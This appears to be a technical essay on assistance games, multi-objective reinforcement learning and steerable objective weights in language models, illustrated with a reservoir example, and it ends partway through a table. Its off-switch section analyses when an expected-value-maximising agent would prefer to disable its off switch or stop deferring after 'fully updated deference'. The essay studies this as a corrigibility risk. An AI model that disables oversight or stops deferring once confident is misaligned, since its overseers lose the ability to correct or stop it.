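Almost all the gain here comes simply from the agent learning from her. Deliberate teaching adds little, but it makes three possible signals nearly as useful as an exact number. Teaching can matter more in larger problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions, and an agent that learned from instructive demonstrations did significantly better than one that learned from demonstrations of the best behaviour.

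### When all the talking comes first

The paperclip game has a learning phase, then a phase in which the agent works alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the second phase, the agent should maximise the reward for the mean of θ given what it has learned. This is the rule derived earlier for weighted sums.

Training a coverage set, asking for the weights and then running a policy is therefore an assistance game in which all communication comes before the agent acts. In another special case, which Turner calls a delayed specification assistance game, someone announces the reward at a random time.

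In 2020 Rohin Shah and colleagues compared agents that learn a reward and then act on it with agents that do both under a single policy. They argued that an agent with a single policy can help people more because it can choose questions based on how the answers would affect its actions. It can also wait to ask until the answers matter, and meanwhile start work that will be useful whatever the answers are.

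Suppose that in seven years out of ten the spring rains meet both demands in full, so the weights make no difference. In a dry year the agent chooses between A, B and C, every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and asking whether electricity matters more than irrigation is worth 1.5, as calculated earlier. Suppose also that asking the council takes time worth 0.6. An agent that asks before the rains gains 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.6 = −0.15 on average, which is worse than never asking. An agent that waits and asks only in dry years gains 0.3 × (1.5 − 0.6) = 0.27 on average. While it waits, it can clear the canals and service the turbines, which the council will want in working order under almost any weights.

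People may also give better answers later. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2020) points out that people often define rewards and record demonstrations before training begins, when they are least sure what information would help the agent. An agent that learns as it works can also learn from actions people take for their own reasons, such as a farmer opening a side gate by hand.

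Engineers could add some of this to a coverage set, for instance by telling the operator to consult the council only in dry years. But the single policy works out such rules itself, including for situations the engineers didn't foresee. It can also account for the effort of answering. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), the assistant considers how much effort the user would need to evaluate a proposal when it chooses what to propose.

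### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of the weights also has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision in which an agent is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, but the agent has only probabilities for it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the agent off.

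A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The better of the other two choices is worth max(E[U], 0). The difference, Δ, is the agent's incentive to leave the switch working. Δ is never negative, for the same reason that free information never has negative value in Good's theorem.

Suppose the agent wants to run the turbines hard for a week. This is worth 10 to the council if the agent has understood the council's priorities and −20 if it hasn't. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that the council makes the wrong decision 10% of the time in either case.

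| Chance that the plan is harmful | Value of acting at once | Gain from waiting, perfect council | Gain from waiting, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 0.2 | −0.81 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | −1 |

The incentive shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, falling to zero if the council is perfect. If the council sometimes errs, the incentive becomes negative once the agent is about 95% sure of its plan, and an agent that only maximises expected value would then prefer to disable the switch.

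Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which is large when her approval closely tracks the action's value. C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if her interruptions were unrelated to U, as a power cut caused by lightning would be. Waiting is worthwhile only if the first term is larger. It isn't larger in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

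In the paper's calculations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthened the agent's incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### Deference after learning

The table illustrates an objection that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. An assistant in such a game tries to learn what people want. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them, it learns nothing new from their objections, so it has no further reason to defer to them.

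That would do little harm if what it had learned was right, but the engineers may have left something out of Θ. Suppose they listed electricity and irrigation, but the council also cares about fish and stops the agent whenever low water threatens them. The agent can interpret these interruptions only as evidence about w or as mistakes. It may become confident about w and treat the remaining interruptions as mistakes, which puts it in the bottom rows of the table. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot that follows a person's orders except when it thinks it can do better. If its model of her preferences omits something she cares about, it goes on making bad choices with positive probability indefinitely.

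One reply is that an agent that knows what people want may still have reason to wait for them, because they may know facts that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in a footnote. If a council has seen an engineer's report of a crack in the dam, it should be able to stop the agent, however well the agent understands the council's priorities. But the agent will wait only if it thinks people might have such information.

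Another reply is to give the agent a prior broad enough that it always leaves some probability for objectives nobody listed. This makes the agent less useful, as described above, and someone still has to specify how an unlisted objective would affect people's behaviour. Under both replies, the designers no longer have to commit early to the weights, but they must still get a list of objectives and a model of the person right in advance.

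Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to seek information, which isn't quite the same as a reason to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person is the agent's only source of information about U. In the first row of the table, waiting for a council that errs 10% of the time has an expected value of 6.8. If the agent could disable the switch and run its own study with a 5% error rate, the expected value would rise to 7.4.

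The philosopher Sven Neth gives two more reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, like the engineers who would rather not hear which party controls the council. Or it might value learning but not be certain that waiting will reveal people's actual preferences.

Designers could answer the first objection by building an agent that meets the assumptions of Good's theorem, although engineers who train a neural network don't choose its decision rule directly. The formula for Δ partly answers the second, since it allows for human error and can still favour waiting. But under the formula, whether the agent defers depends on how uncertain it is and how reliable it thinks people are. A designer who needs the switch to work in every case shouldn't rely on the agent's uncertainty alone.

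### A test in Minecraft

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one based on the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint the assistant can't see. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, which allows more than 20,000 actions and about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person and the assistant both receive +1 for every correct change to a block and −1 for every incorrect one.

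The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training about where to put blocks were wrong. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network predicts the blueprint from what the person has done so far, and another predicts what she will do next. The assistant uses both predictions to simulate sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go, and picks a promising one.

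They tested the assistants with a simulated person, on houses that weren't in the training data:

| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Person's building actions | Share of house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO | 0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO, best modified version | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on how companies train language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next. The other learned the same thing and was then trained to imitate an expert human assistant. Working with a more realistic simulated person, these assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, against 26% for AssistanceZero. The researchers didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the assistant's actions, because it is hard to say whether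 a single step left or right helped.

Real people then built the same house with different assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. It dug out foundations once they had marked the outline, and when someone removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

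This is good evidence that an agent can learn a complicated goal while helping with it. It is weaker evidence about when to choose weights, since the researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with an adjustable policy. Engineers could train a policy that takes the blueprint as an input, but the person would have to specify a whole house before getting any help. At the reservoir, she has to specify only one number. The case for learning the goal while helping is much stronger when the goal is long and tedious to describe.

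### The model of the person

AssistanceZero needed a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues made eight, some of which learned from 18 recorded sessions with five people. The simulated people that only maximised the reward built far faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Those that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, finishing at most 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for the human subjects. Combining imitation with planning gave the best results.

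*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still discovering which of several options they like. In simulations, an assistant that accounted for this learning improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner. An assistant that assumed people already knew their preferences and only occasionally chose wrongly sometimes left them worse off than they would have been alone. This matters for decision support because committees often work out their priorities by looking at results.

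Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much can depend on how an agent interprets a single action. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. The person goes first.

Suppose the robot starts by giving the first shape a probability of 0.2, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the first shape would certainly do this, and someone who wanted the second might do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The second shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person had put her block on top, the robot would have been sure that she wanted the second shape.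 So she can't get the first shape whatever she does. The same is true whenever the initial probability is below one third.

The method adds one round of reasoning about what the person expects the robot to do. Someone who wanted the second shape would do better to put her block on top, because the robot would then be certain to finish it correctly. A block at the side must therefore mean she wants the first shape. The robot becomes certain which shape she wants after one action and can build either on request.

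The method gives the best possible result in games called action-separable, where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by giving it. The calculation is also fast, taking time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions for each player. The only test so far is this small simulated example, and the method has not yet been extended to games where one action is the best signal for several goals.

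The method also assumes that the person is deliberately signalling. The table shows how often the robot would build the right shape if the initial probability of 0.2 were accurate.

| Robot | Person signals deliberately | Person just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 80% | 80% |
| One extra round of reasoning | 100% | 60% |

Someone who wants the second shape but starts at the side gets the wrong shape from the more sophisticated robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that others have raised this concern, and reply that their robot still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. That is a good argument for users who can learn the convention, but not for those who don't know there is one. Hadfield-Menell finds the same risk in a different game. If a person and a robot use her actions purely as signals, the robot can learn as well as possible, but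 the pair can do arbitrarily badly if they use different codes.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The two players might learn a code by working together repeatedly. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for doing so in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each of T rounds, the person sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

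The measure of success is assistance regret, the gap between what the person and assistant earned together and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences. The target for the algorithms is 1 − 1/e of that best total, or about 63%. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this target grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the person and assistant start with a shared rule for translating sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as about √T, nearly the best possible rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds without the shared rule and 100 times as many with it.

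The authors prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 63% with similarly small regret, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different (RP and NP) are the same. The difficulty comes from the number of possible codes. Even a game with ten preferences and five actions for each player has about 30 billion pairs of policies. The limit applies to the worst case, so a particular game may be much easier.

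Coverage sets have a similar problem. Each action available to the person calls up one response from the assistant, so choosing the best response to each action is much like choosing a limited set of policies for users with different weights. Extra actions have diminishing returns, as extra policies do, and the paper's algorithms rely on that property. The result is a poor reason to prefer a coverage set if the engineers can train only a few policies. If they can train a policy for every trade-off and the person can state her weights, she and the assistant need no code to communicate them.

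The person's preferences can change from round to round in this model, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the guarantees don't cover an assistant that influences what people want.

### Helping without inferring the goal

Another approach avoids inferring the goal at all. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, reward an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, which measures how much her actions can affect the state she ends up in. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of her actions and the final state. When actions have predictable results, it is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. The assistant maximises

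ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

where the ordinary reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

They compared this with inferring the goal in a gridworld where heavy blocks surround a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which square she wants to reach. These are the results over 100 trials with the person starting in the centre:

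| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Infers it from two squares, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two squares, right one missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

When inference failed, it was because the assistant had put a block on the person's goal. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither made progress. The empowerment method avoided this but was slower. An assistant that planned its own learning, as in a full assistance game, might have moved the block to see what she did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that empowerment beats assistance games in general.

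*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives some theoretical support for the approach. It proves that, for a very patient and noisily rational person, the expected reward sets an upper limit on how much information her next actions can carry about her reward function. An assistant that increases this information therefore also raises the minimum reward she can expect.

Empowerment also addresses the earlier worry about an agent that takes over the canal gates to protect its own options. An agent that maximised the farmers' empowerment would have a reason to leave them in control of the gates. But the power company wants control of the same water, so the designers would still have to choose how much weight to give each party's empowerment. The measure counts every distinguishable outcome equally, so a hundred slightly different water levels can count for more than the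 difference between a good harvest and none.

### What a menu offers

An assistance game makes better use of a person's time than a coverage set if the agent has a good model of her, but engineers can train a coverage set without such a model. To train A, B and C, they need a simulator of the dam and a way to measure electricity and irrigation. They don't need to know how councillors answer questions, how often they make mistakes, or whether they choose their actions to send a message. A mistake about any of these can affect everything an assistance policy learns, but with a coverage set it can affect only the choice among policies that already work as described.

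People can also inspect a coverage set before any policy in it is used. The council can see how much electricity and irrigation each policy provides, argue about the policies, ask an outside expert to test them, and record why it chose one. An assistance policy's behavior depends on everything it has observed and how it interpreted those observations, so it is much harder to show a committee what it is agreeing to.

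The standard game also assumes one person who already knows θ. A council whose members disagree, or that has no settled view, doesn't fit this assumption, but it can still look at a list and vote. Hadfield-Menell says in the interview with Filan that the real problem involves several people and rewards that change over time. He describes assistance games as primarily an analytical tool and doesn't claim that building current systems as solutions to them would meaningfully reduce the risk from very advanced AI.

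Engineers can combine the two approaches when the number of objectives is small. They could train A, B and C first, then add a program that keeps probabilities for w, runs the best policy for the mean of w, and consults the council when an answer might change that choice. The program would need a model of how the council's answers relate to w. If that model were wrong, engineers could replace it without retraining the policies.

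## How many policies and how much data it takes to cover every weight

Training A, B and C in advance takes little work because the reservoir needs only three policies. Larger problems can need only a handful of policies or millions, depending on which users the set must serve and how close to the best result each user must get. The amount of data an agent needs scales differently, and may grow much more slowly than the number of policies.

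### A front of a million plans

Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, describe a problem whose Pareto front doubles in size with each extra state. For a reservoir version, suppose the operator decides each season whether to send all of that season's water to the turbines or to the fields. The first season's water is worth 1 unit wherever it goes, the second season's 2 units, the third's 4, and so on. Three seasons allow eight plans, with results from (0, 7) to (7, 0). The two numbers always add up to 7, so no plan dominates another and all eight are on the front. With twenty seasons, the front contains all 2²⁰ plans, just over a million.

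The front is so large because every plan has a different result. If each season's water were worth 1 unit, twenty seasons would still allow a million plans, but these would have only 21 different results, from (0, 20) to (20, 0). Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, prove that the number of Pareto-optimal results is at most

(R × d + 1)^(q − 1)

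where q is the number of objectives, d is the largest number of steps and R is the gap between the largest and smallest reward for a step. They need four conditions: the number of steps has a limit, rewards are whole numbers within fixed bounds, every action has a certain outcome, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

If any one of these fails, the number of results can grow exponentially. With a discount factor of ½, for example, each season's water counts half as much as the previous season's, so the rewards are again weighted by powers of two. If the process never ends, the front can be infinite even with a single state, because a policy may act differently each time it returns there. Few real problems meet all four conditions, so a designer who wants every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy usually can't get them all.

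### Weighted sums need far fewer

In the doubling example, the convex coverage set contains only two of the million plans. All the results lie on one straight line, so for a user with a weighted-sum preference, the best plan is always at one end of it. That plan is all electricity if w is above 0.5 and all irrigation if w is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every plan ties.

The saving can also be large in less extreme cases. Suppose season i offers a choice between eᵢ units of electricity and fᵢ units of irrigation, and these amounts vary by season. For a given w, the operator should choose electricity whenever w is above fᵢ / (eᵢ + fᵢ). As w rises from 0 to 1, the best choice in each season switches once from irrigation to electricity, so twenty seasons need at most 21 policies. This count assumes that the seasons don't affect each other. If water saved in one season is available in the next,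 the best choice for a season may switch back and forth as w rises, and more policies may be needed.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) uses a similar pattern to compute exact fronts. The policies it covers choose actions based only on the present state, and they may randomise. Plotted as points, the average returns of all these policies fill a solid with flat faces. The corners of the solid correspond to deterministic policies, and the policies at the corners on the Pareto front form a convex coverage set. The paper proves that the policies at two neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action they take in just one state, as when w passes one season's threshold.

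The algorithm picks any positive weights and solves the resulting single-objective problem, which gives a policy at one corner of the front. It then evaluates every policy that differs from that one in a single state, discards the dominated ones, and finds which of the rest are neighbouring corners. It repeats this from each new corner until there are no more.

An older method, optimistic linear support, finds the weights at which a new policy could improve the set most, solves the single-objective problem for those weights, and repeats. It solves a complete problem for every corner, while the newer algorithm solves one at the start and then only evaluates policies. That can still be a lot of work, because with 1,000 states and 10 actions, each corner has 9,000 policies to evaluate.

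Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on environments with 5 and 8 states and three or four objectives. It found the whole front each time, and its running time grew much more slowly than that of the methods they compared it with. With 8 states and 7 actions there are about 5.8 million deterministic policies, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. These problems are tiny compared with running a real dam, and the algorithm assumes that the engineers know exactly how the environment behaves.

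### Settling for nearly the best

Engineers can make the set much smaller by accepting policies that are nearly as good as the best. A set is an ε-cover of the front if, for every policy on the front, it contains one that is within a factor of 1 + ε on every objective. With ε = 0.1, a policy worth (100, 50) can replace one worth (110, 55).

To see how large a cover might have to be, suppose every objective's value lies between 1 and K. Divide each objective's range into cells, with each cell's upper end 1 + ε times its lower end. For ε = 0.1, the first runs from 1 to 1.1, the next from 1.1 to 1.21, and so on. Dividing all n objectives this way produces a grid with at most

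⌈log K / log(1 + ε)⌉ⁿ

cells, where the brackets mean rounding up. Any two policies in the same cell are within a factor of 1 + ε of each other on every objective, so the engineers need at most one policy from each cell.

With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, log K / log(1 + ε) is about 72.5, so each objective has 73 cells. The last column of the table uses an improvement that Perny and colleagues describe. Among policies that share a cell on every objective but the last, we only need one from the highest occupied cell on the last objective, which lowers the exponent to n − 1.

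| Objectives | Cells in the grid | Policies needed at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,329 | 73 |
| 3 | 389,017 | 5,329 |
| 5 | about 2.1 billion | about 28 million |

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. It can affect K, since longer problems often have larger totals, but only through a logarithm. In the doubling example with twenty seasons, 146 policies are enough to cover a front of more than a million points within 10%. But each additional objective multiplies the bound by 73.

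These figures are upper bounds because they count a policy for every cell that could need one, and most of those cells may be empty. One policy can also cover several cells. Perny and colleagues tested this on a variant of the doubling example with 2³⁰ Pareto-optimal results, about a billion. At ε = 0.1, the grid method kept 194 policies, while a method that finds the smallest possible cover needed 8. That method works for two objectives, and the researchers knew of no equivalent for three or more.

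An ε-cover also serves users with weighted-sum preferences. If one policy is within a factor of 1.1 of another on every objective, it is also within that factor on any weighted sum of them, so no user loses more than about 9% of their best score. But the cover may contain policies these users don't need. At the reservoir, A and B alone are enough to get within a factor of 1.2 of the best score for every w. The worst case is w = 0.5, where they score 5 and C scores 6. An ε-cover with ε = 0.2 still needs all four policies, because neither A nor B is within a factor of 1.2 of C or D on both objectives.

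*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) studies agents that maximise long-run averages. For these agents, the computing time needed to approximate the front is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε, but exponential in the number of objectives. Having many objectives should therefore concern a designer more than having many states.

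Mandow and colleagues use a simpler method, rounding the results to a fixed precision at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, twenty steps and a precision of 0.1, their bound is 210 results for two objectives and about 1.9 billion for five. They report good approximations in experiments, but rounding errors can build up. In this case, twenty errors of up to 0.05 each could add up to 1.

Knowing even a little about the users can help more than a better algorithm. Perny and colleagues consider users who care about fairness and so prefer the more even of two results with the same total, such as (10, 10) over (14, 6). For these users, only two of the million plans in the doubling example remain, those that divide the total almost equally. In tests with 50 states, three objectives and ε = 0.05, covering the whole front and then picking out the fair policies took 266 seconds on average, while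 searching for the fair ones directly took 5.4 seconds. A council that can't give its weights today may still be able to say that it wants an even split, provided the objectives are in comparable units.

### Data for unknown weights and unknown rewards

A million policies require less than a million times as much data as one policy, because they can share data. When an agent releases water from a dam and sees how far the level drops, what it learns about the dam holds for any weights. Theorists have worked out how much more an agent must explore if it learns the weights, or the entire reward, only after exploring.

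Their results use a simplified setting. The agent works in episodes of H steps and returns to the start after each one. There are S states and A actions, and the agent keeps separate records for every combination of the two (a "tabular" method). Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know how its actions change the state, and must end up with a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. (This ε is an amount of reward, not a percentage.)

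An agent that knows the reward from the start needs about H²SA/ε² episodes. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shows that if someone may ask for any reward after exploration ends, the agent needs at least H²S²A/ε², which is S times as many. The paper's algorithm needs about H⁵S²A/ε², and later algorithms have reduced the power of H.

The extra factor of S arises because an agent that doesn't know the reward has to learn more about each action. Suppose an action can lead to any of 1,000 states. If the agent knows the reward, it needs only the average value of the states the action leads to, which is one number. Otherwise, it has to estimate the probability of reaching each state, because any combination of them may be rewarded later.

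Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study the case closest to deferral. The agent knows how each of d objectives is scored but learns the weights only after exploring. They prove that it needs at least min{d, S} × H²SA/ε² episodes, and give an algorithm that needs about min{d, S} × H³SA/ε². The factor d comes from having to be accurate for all weights at once. Similar weights give similar scores, so the agent only needs to be accurate on a fine grid of weights. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, but the data needed grows only with the logarithm of that number, so roughly in proportion to d.

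The example environment has 1,000 states, 10 actions, 3 objectives and episodes of 10 steps, with ε set to 0.1, or 1% of the largest possible total. The table assumes the environment follows the same rules at every step. It omits constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks, so the rows can only be compared roughly.

| Unknown during exploration | Episodes needed at least | Episodes that are enough |
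|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the reward | 100 million | 100 million |
| The weights on 3 objectives | 300 million | 3 billion |
| The whole reward | 100 billion | 100 billion |

Leaving the weights open therefore multiplies the data needed by between 3 and 30, compared with 1,000 for leaving the whole reward open. The gap between 3 and 30 is a factor of H, which Wu and colleagues attribute to an exploration method that can't use the weights. They leave closing the gap as an open problem. Collecting fresh data for each of 100 possible weight settings would multiply the data by 100, so exploring once for all of them takes less data even if the multiplier is 30.

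These figures describe a worst case. A real dam may be much easier to learn, and an agent that uses a neural network can share what it learns between similar states, so the table is a poor guide to how much data such an agent would need in practice.

Some agents also have to earn reward while they learn. Wu and colleagues study an agent that receives new weights at the start of every episode, possibly chosen to make it perform as badly as possible. They measure how much reward it loses over K episodes compared with always using the best policy for the current weights. Their algorithm keeps this total loss to about √(min{d, S} × H²SAK), which is nearly the best possible, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as K grows. An agent with one fixed policy can't achieve this. If w keeps switching between 0.9 and 0.1 and the agent always uses C, it loses 3 points in every episode,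 however long it trains.

### When a list of possible rewards helps

Engineers may be able to list the rewards that someone might ask for later. With three objectives, for instance, there are 5,151 ways to choose weights in steps of 0.01. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, show that an agent with a list of moderate length needs about

H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε

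episodes. Their environments may follow different rules at each step, which adds a factor of H even when the reward is known. The first term is the same as for a known reward, so a designer might conclude that a list makes waiting almost free.

At realistic accuracies it doesn't, because the second term is much larger. In the example above, the first term is a billion episodes and the second is a trillion. An agent also needs about a trillion episodes to prepare for any reward in such an environment. Ridel and Cohen prove a lower bound of H³S²A/ε² for that case, which matches an algorithm from 2021. With the list, the first term dominates only if ε is below 1/(HS), or 0.0001 here, and an agent would then need about a thousand trillion episodes.

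Their result is still a large improvement, since the second term of the best earlier method was about 10²³ in this example. Wu and colleagues' result also holds only when ε is small enough, so the figure of 3 billion may be too optimistic.

### Storing a model instead of policies

With any of these exploration methods, the engineers can defer planning as well as choosing the weights. The agent explores, and the engineers use its data to estimate the probability of each next state given the present state and action. They store this model and use it to compute a policy when the council announces its weights.

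Planning takes little computation at this scale. Value iteration, a standard method, works backwards from the last step to calculate the best action in each state. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, it takes about 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. The model contains 10 million probabilities. A policy that can vary by step is a list of 10,000 actions, so the model takes up about as much space as 1,000 policies.

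A stored model can produce the best policy for weights that nobody included in the stored set, and it can do so from the reservoir's present level. The present level matters if the dam has run for months before the council decides, because the stored values of A, B and C apply only to a full reservoir. With data from reward-free exploration, the engineers could also add an objective they had forgotten, such as protecting fish, as long as the model's states include the conditions fish need.

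But the guarantees don't ensure that the model is accurate in states so hard to reach that the agent can't collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues set these aside because states that no policy is likely to reach contribute little to the expected total from the usual starting point. In the example, their threshold would be a chance of one in two million per episode. If an unusual flood later put the dam in one of those states, the model might be badly wrong about what would happen next. This matters most to a council that won't accept even a tiny increase in the risk of disaster.

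Planning late also delays testing, because a committee can't inspect policies that don't exist yet, although the engineers could compute a few as samples. Some systems also take too long to plan for. The public transport operator described earlier computes its set of policies in advance because it can't work out a new plan every morning. If a system like that stored only a model, it would have to do the planning later, when there is less time for it.

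### Training now or retraining later

So far, we have compared deferral with an irreversible commitment. In practice, engineers can often train one policy now and another later if the weights change. Let T be the cost of training one policy, m the number of policies in the set, and r the probability that the weights will change enough to require a different policy. Let D be the loss from running the old policy during retraining.

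Training the whole set now costs mT. Training one policy costs T now, plus T + D with probability r. Training the set is therefore cheaper when mT < T + r(T + D), or

(m − 1)T < r(T + D)

If nothing is lost during retraining (D = 0), a set of two or more policies is never worth training in advance, since r is at most 1. The engineers should instead wait and train only what they turn out to need. Even when a change is certain, D has to be larger than (m − 2)T for a set of m policies to be worth training.

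Suppose w is 0.5 today and may move to 0.9 or 0.1. The engineers can train C alone, or train A, B and C. Training each policy uses resources worth 2 points. If w moves, C scores 6 per season instead of the 9 that A or B would score, so the engineers lose 3 points for each season they spend retraining.

| Time needed to retrain | D | Train all three now if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Half a season | 1.5 | never |
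| One season | 3 | 0.80 |
| Two seasons | 6 | 0.50 |
| Four seasons | 12 | 0.29 |

D should include only the losses that stored policies would prevent. If the council takes a year to notice that its priorities have changed, the wrong policy runs for that year whether or not other policies are stored.

When the weights may change several times, r becomes the expected number of times the engineers would need a policy they hadn't already trained. Switching back to an old policy doesn't count if they have kept it. The left side changes when policies share data. If collecting data is the main expense, preparing for every weight in the 1,000-state example costs between 3T and 30T, however many policies the set contains. The extra cost is therefore between 2T and 29T. The same figures apply to a stored model if planning costs almost nothing.

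The rule compares training the whole set with training one policy, but training part of the set may be better than either. Suppose retraining takes two seasons, and w has a 45% chance of moving to 0.9 and a 5% chance of moving to 0.1. Training all three policies costs 6 points, and training only C costs the same, 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. Training A and C now, and B only if the council needs it, costs 4 + 0.05 × 8 = 4.4. An extra policy is worth training in advance when T is less than the probability of needing it multiplied by T + D. In a set of thousands, few policies are likely to meet that condition.

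## What adjustable weights cost in trained networks and language models

One neural network can produce many policies, so the retraining rule's assumption that every extra policy needs its own training run need not hold. Some methods of keeping the objective weights adjustable take no more training than a single fixed policy. However, they may produce responses more slowly, need more memory, or perform worse at a given setting than a policy trained for that setting alone.

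Most of the recent measurements come from language models. To fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, developers let it write answers, score them with reward models (networks trained to predict human judgements), and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Helpfulness and harmlessness are common objectives, and they conflict when someone asks for dangerous advice. To save memory, developers often freeze the original model and train only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. (Engineers also call a network's parameters its weights, but here "weights" always means objective weights.)

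### How the methods work

The simplest method is to train a separate model for each weight setting, for example eleven models for weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each answer comes from a single model at normal speed, but users can choose only from those eleven trade-offs.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a preference-conditioned policy with a method called MAESTRO. For each training example, MAESTRO draws weights at random, writes them into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and uses the same weights to score the answer. This takes one training run and produces one model. Users can ask for any weights, but the network may not have learned to respond to them.

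Other methods train one expert per objective and combine the experts later. Rewarded Soup averages their parameters. With two experts, a user who puts 70% of the weight on helpfulness gets a network whose parameters are 0.7 times the helpfulness expert's plus 0.3 times the other's. The experts must share an architecture and a starting point. Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, combines their predictions instead. Suppose one expert gives "Sure" a 90% chance of being the next word and "Sorry" 10%, and the other gives them 20% and 80%. With equal weights, MOD multiplies the two chances for each word, takes square roots and rescales, which gives 60% and 40%. MOD has to run every expert for every word. Neither method trains the combinations, so averaging A's and B's networks may not produce a policy as good as C.

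Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, keep one adapter per objective but train the adapters together. Their method, LambdaMix, picks weights, blends the adapters in those proportions, and scores the blended model's answers with the same weights. Both adapters then learn from the scored answers.

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model itself unchanged. For each token (a word or part of a word), it runs the model once with no instructions, once with all the objectives in the prompt, and once with each objective alone. If a prompt asking for humour makes a token more likely, MATO treats that token as good for humour. It combines these signals using the user's weights, then refines the resulting probabilities in 80 small steps before choosing the token.

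| Method | Training runs | What is stored | Model runs per token | Trade-offs available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | One per setting | A model or adapter per setting | One | Only those trained |
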